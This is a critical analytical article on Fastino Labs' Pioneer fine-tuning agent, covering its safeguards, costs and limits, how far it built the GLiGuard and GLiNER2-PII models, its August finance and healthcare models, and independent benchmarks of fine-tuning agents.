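This is good troubleshooting, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the changes. Raising the threshold requires no training, and Fastino doesn't report the result of that change alone. An F1 of 0.81 is also low for CoNLL-2003, where encoders trained on its standard training set have scored above 0.90 for years.

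### Safeguards against overfitting

An agent that keeps fixing the latest failures can easily damage abilities the model already had. Pioneer guards against this with rollback, replay and the limit of two regressions. It also tests each promising repair on the previous version's evaluation set, where the new model may again have at most two regressions.

These checks don't guarantee the "monotonically non-decreasing performance" that Atreja and colleagues claim for successive updates. Each update can get two previously correct examples wrong and still pass, and the extra check goes back only one version, so small losses could add up over many updates without triggering a rollback. The regression set is also only a sample. In the CLINC150 repair, it had 198 of the 2,546 successes, so two regressions there could mean about 26 in the full log.

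Another safeguard helps people decide which outputs to review. Models are often confident when they are wrong, so Pioneer adjusts a model's confidence using its past accuracy on the same label:

adjusted confidence = w × past accuracy + (1 − w) × raw confidence

With w = 0.5, a prediction's confidence drops from 95% to 77.5% if the model gets that label right 60% of the time. A reviewer is then more likely to check the prediction. When the reviewer corrects a prediction, the system looks for similar texts and applies the correction to them.

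### Costs and limits

Atreja and colleagues estimate that the runs cost between $3.48, for the one-hour CLINC150 repair, and $54.98, for 10 hours on XSum. They compare these costs with an engineer's rate of $150 an hour, but they didn't measure how long an engineer would need. They acknowledge that for simple jobs with clean data, an engineer might get equally good results more efficiently.

The Claude portion of each bill is almost exactly $2 an hour, so it appears to come from a formula rather than invoices. The formula assumes about 3 million input tokens in a 12-hour run. This seems low for an agent that can take hundreds of turns, because each turn normally sends much of the earlier conversation back to the model. At 500 turns, that is only 6,000 input tokens per turn. Discounts for repeated text would offset part of the difference in cost.

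Pioneer supports only a few model families, and at the time of the paper it couldn't use reinforcement learning or train on human preferences between answers. Performance usually peaked after two to four attempts and then declined. Rollback protected the final model, but the later attempts wasted computing time. Training could also make an already strong base model worse at first. Qwen3-8B fell from 91.7% to 87.8% on ARC-Challenge before it recovered.

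The agent can make basic mistakes too. In one run, accuracy dropped to 11% because the agent tested the model without the required system prompt, despite explicit instructions to include it. Repairs also depend on reliable verdicts about which outputs were wrong, so Pioneer can't repair a model if the company doesn't already check its outputs.

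## How much of the two models the agent built

Fastino credits Pioneer with all the training texts for GLiNER2-PII and an unstated number of those for GLiGuard. It doesn't credit the agent with designing, training or testing either model. The company describes an agent doing the whole job only for the finance and healthcare models it released in August 2026.

### Who did what

When Fastino Labs launched Pioneer in April, it promised open models "fine-tuned with Pioneer". GLiGuard and GLiNER2-PII came out three weeks later, so it would be natural to take them for the first of these. The papers, launch posts and model card describe a narrower role for the agent:

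| Stage | GLiNER2-PII | GLiGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | Not stated | Not stated |
| List of labels | The data generator received a finished list of 42 types; its author is not stated | Fastino's researchers |
| Architecture | GLiNER2, from 2025 | GLiNER2, from 2025 |
| Training texts | Pioneer's data generator, prompting GPT-5.4 | WildGuardTrain, plus an unstated number from Pioneer |
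| Labels on the texts | The same generator, with no human check | WildGuardTrain for safety and refusal, GPT-4.1 for harm and jailbreaks; not stated for Pioneer's texts |
| Training runs | "We"; settings and number of runs not stated | "We"; settings published, number of runs not stated |
| Evaluation | Fastino's researchers chose the benchmark | Fastino's researchers chose the benchmarks and the override rule, and read through errors |

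The "we" by itself is weak evidence that the agent didn't do the training. Researchers often write that they trained a model when software did most of the work. A Fastino researcher could have directed the agent through Pioneer's Agent Mode and truthfully written "we fine-tuned GLiNER2".

Other details suggest that the agent didn't run the training. A GLiNER2 run in Pioneer normally takes 2 to 5 minutes, and fitting GLiGuard's roughly 217,000 training steps into that time would require more than 700 steps a second. Pioneer may be able to launch longer runs, but its developers don't describe runs of that kind.

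GLiNER2-PII marks too many words as names, a fault that Pioneer can also address. Zaratiana and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each label or calibrating on a small validation set, and Pioneer had already raised the threshold when it repaired GLiNER2 on news stories. If Pioneer had taken GLiNER2-PII through its full cycle of testing and repair, it would probably have tried this before the release. Pioneer also sets aside a validation set before it trains anything, but the technical report on GLiNER2-PII doesn't mention one.

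### The case for GLiNER2-PII

Fastino generally argues that training is the easy part. A post on Pioneer's website describes other decisions as hard, including which data to collect or discard, how to define the task and which failures training can fix. Newhauser and Zaratiana make a similar argument about GLiNER2-PII when they call its data the core breakthrough.

GLiNER2-PII's architecture already existed, and Fastino describes no unusual training method, so anything the model can do that GLiNER2 couldn't came from the 4,910 training texts. If an agent produced those texts, it could fairly be said to have produced most of what is new in the model.

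It isn't clear that an agent generated the synthetic data. The launch post credits "Pioneer's synthetic data agent", while the technical report and Fastino's model card credit a data-generation framework that Pioneer also uses. The framework derives its own rules for the texts, which saves a person some effort, but after that it only fills in prompts and stores the answers. It would run the same way whether Claude or a Fastino employee started it.

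Fastino hasn't said who started the text generation, or whether anyone looked at the first few hundred texts and changed the description. The generator also received the list of 42 PII types, so someone had already defined the task, which is one of the hard decisions. Pioneer's website describes a much more independent process, in which a user types "build me a PII detection model" and the agent does the research, prepares the data, and trains and tests the model. Fastino built a PII detection model a few weeks after launching this service, but has never said that it used the service in this way.

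### The case for GLiGuard

The agent's role in GLiGuard looks smaller. Newhauser and Zaratiana's paper doesn't mention Pioneer. The agent appears only in their launch post, as the source of extra examples for harms that an early version had confused, such as toxic speech and violence.

The post refers readers to the paper for full training details, but the paper leaves these examples out. The post and the paper also give different starting checkpoints, so they may describe different training runs. If so, the benchmark scores in the paper could come from a version that wasn't trained on Pioneer's data. But an oversight in the paper is at least as likely.

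Nobody outside Fastino can work out Pioneer's share of the GLiGuard data, because the post doesn't include the number of examples Pioneer wrote. If Pioneer wrote as many as it did for GLiNER2-PII, they would make up about 5% of the total. Their effect could be larger than that share suggests because they targeted a known weakness, but Fastino doesn't report scores with and without them.

According to the launch post, the team diagnosed the problem and decided to generate more data, and Pioneer supplied what they asked for. Yet Pioneer's main selling point is that it finds the pattern in a model's failures and decides what data would fix it.

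In its July post on the model that combines moderation with PII detection, Fastino Labs gives Pioneer a larger role, saying the team used the Pioneer API to add jailbreak labels to WildGuardTrain. According to the GLiGuard paper, those labels came from GPT-4.1. Fastino may have relabelled the data for the new model, which it trained on "an enhanced version of the original datasets". In that case, the July post doesn't describe how GLiGuard was built. The post and the paper may also refer to the same labels, which GPT-4.1 could have generated through Pioneer's software.

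An API is a service that a developer's program calls with a specific request, so using one doesn't imply that an agent planned the work. People planned the combined model. After the two models passed 80,000 total downloads in six weeks, the team decided to merge them, partly because GLiNER2 could already handle both kinds of task.

### What would settle the question

To show that an agent mainly built a model, Fastino would need to publish more than a description of the result.

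- **A run log** would list each dataset, training run and score, along with the agent's reasons for the next step. Atreja and colleagues published a condensed version for Pioneer's 11 attempts at ARC-Challenge. Fastino has published nothing like it for GLiGuard or GLiNER2-PII.
- **A record of human decisions** would show what the staff asked for, what they rejected and when they stepped in. The launch posts contain fragments of one, such as the decision to bring in Pioneer for GLiGuard's confusions.
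- **A comparison without the agent** would train the same model on data from another source. Fastino reports none for either model.

The last gap is the most surprising, because GLiNER2 trains in minutes on a dataset of ordinary size. Fastino could train one copy on Pioneer's 4,910 texts and another on 4,910 texts from a plain GPT-5.4 prompt that lists the 42 types, then test both on SPY. A large difference would show that Pioneer's framework adds something to what GPT-5.4 can do alone.

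Zaratiana and colleagues don't report how the untuned GLiNER2 scores on SPY. They compare GLiNER2-PII only with other developers' detectors and an older one by Zaratiana, which all differ from it in architecture, training data and label lists. Its lead of 0.08 over NVIDIA's detector could come from the synthetic texts, the newer base model or both. So no direct test supports the claim that the breakthrough was in the data, regardless of who made that data.

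### The finance and healthcare models

Fastino Labs describes its August models very differently. On the model cards for both the finance and healthcare models, it writes that its Fine-Tuning Agent "autonomously built evaluation sets, curated data, explored training mixtures and hyperparameters", recovered from failed experiments and selected the final version. Both cards cite the Pioneer paper, so the Fine-Tuning Agent is presumably a later form of Pioneer, though Fastino doesn't explain the new name.

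This makes the wording of the May posts more informative. Fastino sells its agent, so it has a strong incentive to advertise what the agent can do alone. When it believed the agent had done a whole job, it said so plainly. In May it had just launched Pioneer and needed examples of the agent's work, yet it credited the agent only with the data.

Both August models use NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as their base, a text-generating model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The agent trained a LoRA adapter for finance on 13,698 examples and another for healthcare on 72,358, in two passes each. According to Open Source For You's *Fastino Labs Releases Open-Weight Finance And Healthcare Models* (2026), the agent finished both in less than a day, working from plain-language prompts.

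The model cards give these scores, all out of 100. An asterisk marks tests for which the agent did not specifically train the model.

| Test | Field | Items | Base model | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Finance | 883 | 15.86 | 59.23 | 43.37 |
| TAT-QA | Finance | 1,668 | 19.01 | 56.63 | 37.62 |
| SEC-Num | Finance | 992 | 79.74 | 87.60 | 7.86 |
| FinEntity | Finance | 197 | 60.16 | 79.54 | 19.38 |
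| BizFinBench | Finance | 690 | 49.65 | 57.46 | 7.81 |
| ConvFinQA* | Finance | 300 | 15.00 | 57.33 | 42.33 |
| FiQA* | Finance | 1,058 | 35.09 | 41.48 | 6.39 |
| HealthBench Pro | Healthcare | 180 | 26.83 | 32.64 | 5.80 |
| HealthAdminBench | Healthcare | Not stated | 25.67 | 29.95 | 4.28 |
| MedAgent | Healthcare | 150 | 36.00 | 40.00 | 4.00 |
| EkaCare* | Healthcare | 1,066 | 12.95 | 32.83 | 19.88 |
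| BC5CDR to BioRED* | Healthcare | 66 | 25.92 | 41.77 | 15.85 |

The headline result is on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company reports. The base model's 15.86% is suspiciously low, because the same model scores almost 80% at extracting numbers from filings in SEC-Num. The model may often have reached a sensible answer but written it in a form the scoring program couldn't use. The agent's training data included "executable reasoning", which would have taught the expected form. Format also accounted for most of Llama 3.2-3B's gain on ARC-Challenge. Fastino doesn't say how much of the 43-point gain on FinQA came from format and how much from better financial reasoning.

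The FinQA score also comes from the dataset's development questions, and the agent used development scores to choose among its experiments, which probably inflates the result a little. That inflation can't account for most of the gain, because the model also improved by 42 points on ConvFinQA, whose questions Fastino held out. However, ConvFinQA is a conversational version of FinQA, so the improvement mainly shows that the skill carries over to a closely related test. The model gained 6 points on FiQA, which is less similar.

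The healthcare results are weaker. On MedAgent, the model completed 60 of 150 tasks, up from 54, a difference that could easily be chance. Open Source For You reports gains on eight medical benchmarks, including a rise from 40.62% to 48.17% on 700 HealthBench conversations. However, the model card has scores for only five tests, and HealthBench Pro is a different test from HealthBench.

Fastino says it removed benchmark items from the training data, compared the two versions under identical settings and kept a separate set of questions for the final scores. These precautions answer some of the objections to the Pioneer paper. But the cards are summaries that omit the agent's prompts, its failed experiments and any log of when people intervened. NVIDIA's announcement of the base model doesn't provide these details either. NVIDIA, which has a product to promote, says that Fastino "customized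 the model" and saw leading accuracy in both fields.

All the comparisons are with the untuned base model, so they show that the agent's training helped, but not that the agent did the work as well as a person would have. The closest thing to a human comparison comes from Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that trained the same NVIDIA model for law and healthcare in a few hours on a single machine. In blind comparisons, judges preferred its healthcare version to the base model 60% of the time. Fastino's tests measure different things, so the results don't show which healthcare model is better.

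Thoughtworks' few hours cast doubt on the contrast Open Source For You draws between the agent's single day and the weeks human teams usually need. Training an adapter is quick for anyone. Teams spend those weeks collecting data, building tests and recovering from mistakes, and Thoughtworks' figure may not include that work. An agent that did all of it in a day would save a lot of time, but showing this would require a record of the hours people spent with the agent and without it.

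### How well agents fine-tune models in outside tests

Independent benchmarks suggest that agents can do the whole job, though usually not as well as the best human teams. The best agent in PostTrainBench, a March 2026 benchmark by Rank and colleagues, averaged 23.2%. That closed only about 15% of the gap between the untuned models, given a few examples in the prompt, and their developers' official versions.

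Agents have improved since then. In the later *TrainExplorer* results, Codex brought a small Qwen model to about four-fifths of the official version's score, while the best agent in March reached less than half. The comparison is rough because the later result covers only one base model.

Neither result fairly compares an agent with a person. Large teams built the official models with far more than the 10 hours of computing time that PostTrainBench allows, which favours the people. But those teams were making general assistants, while each agent could concentrate on one benchmark. A fairer test would give an engineer the same model, GPU and deadline as the agent.

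Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoTrainess* that, besides coding well, such an agent has to plan each round, build suitable data, keep training runs stable, test the results and keep track of everything for hours. *FT-Dojo*, a benchmark from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has 13 fine-tuning tasks in five fields. Its developers also designed an agent for fine-tuning, with structured planning and early checks for failed runs, and it had the best result on 10 of the tasks. This somewhat supports Fastino's decision to surround Claude with rules and a search procedure, although a benchmark's developers have an advantage on their own tasks.

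Fastino's account of GLiGuard and GLiNER2-PII describes people doing most of the work, though an agent could plausibly have built both models from start to finish. GLiNER2-PII would have been a relatively easy job because the base model already extracts entities, a training run is short, and errors are simple to count. Pioneer had also taken GLiNER2 through the whole process for spam detection a month earlier. GLiGuard would have needed a longer training run.
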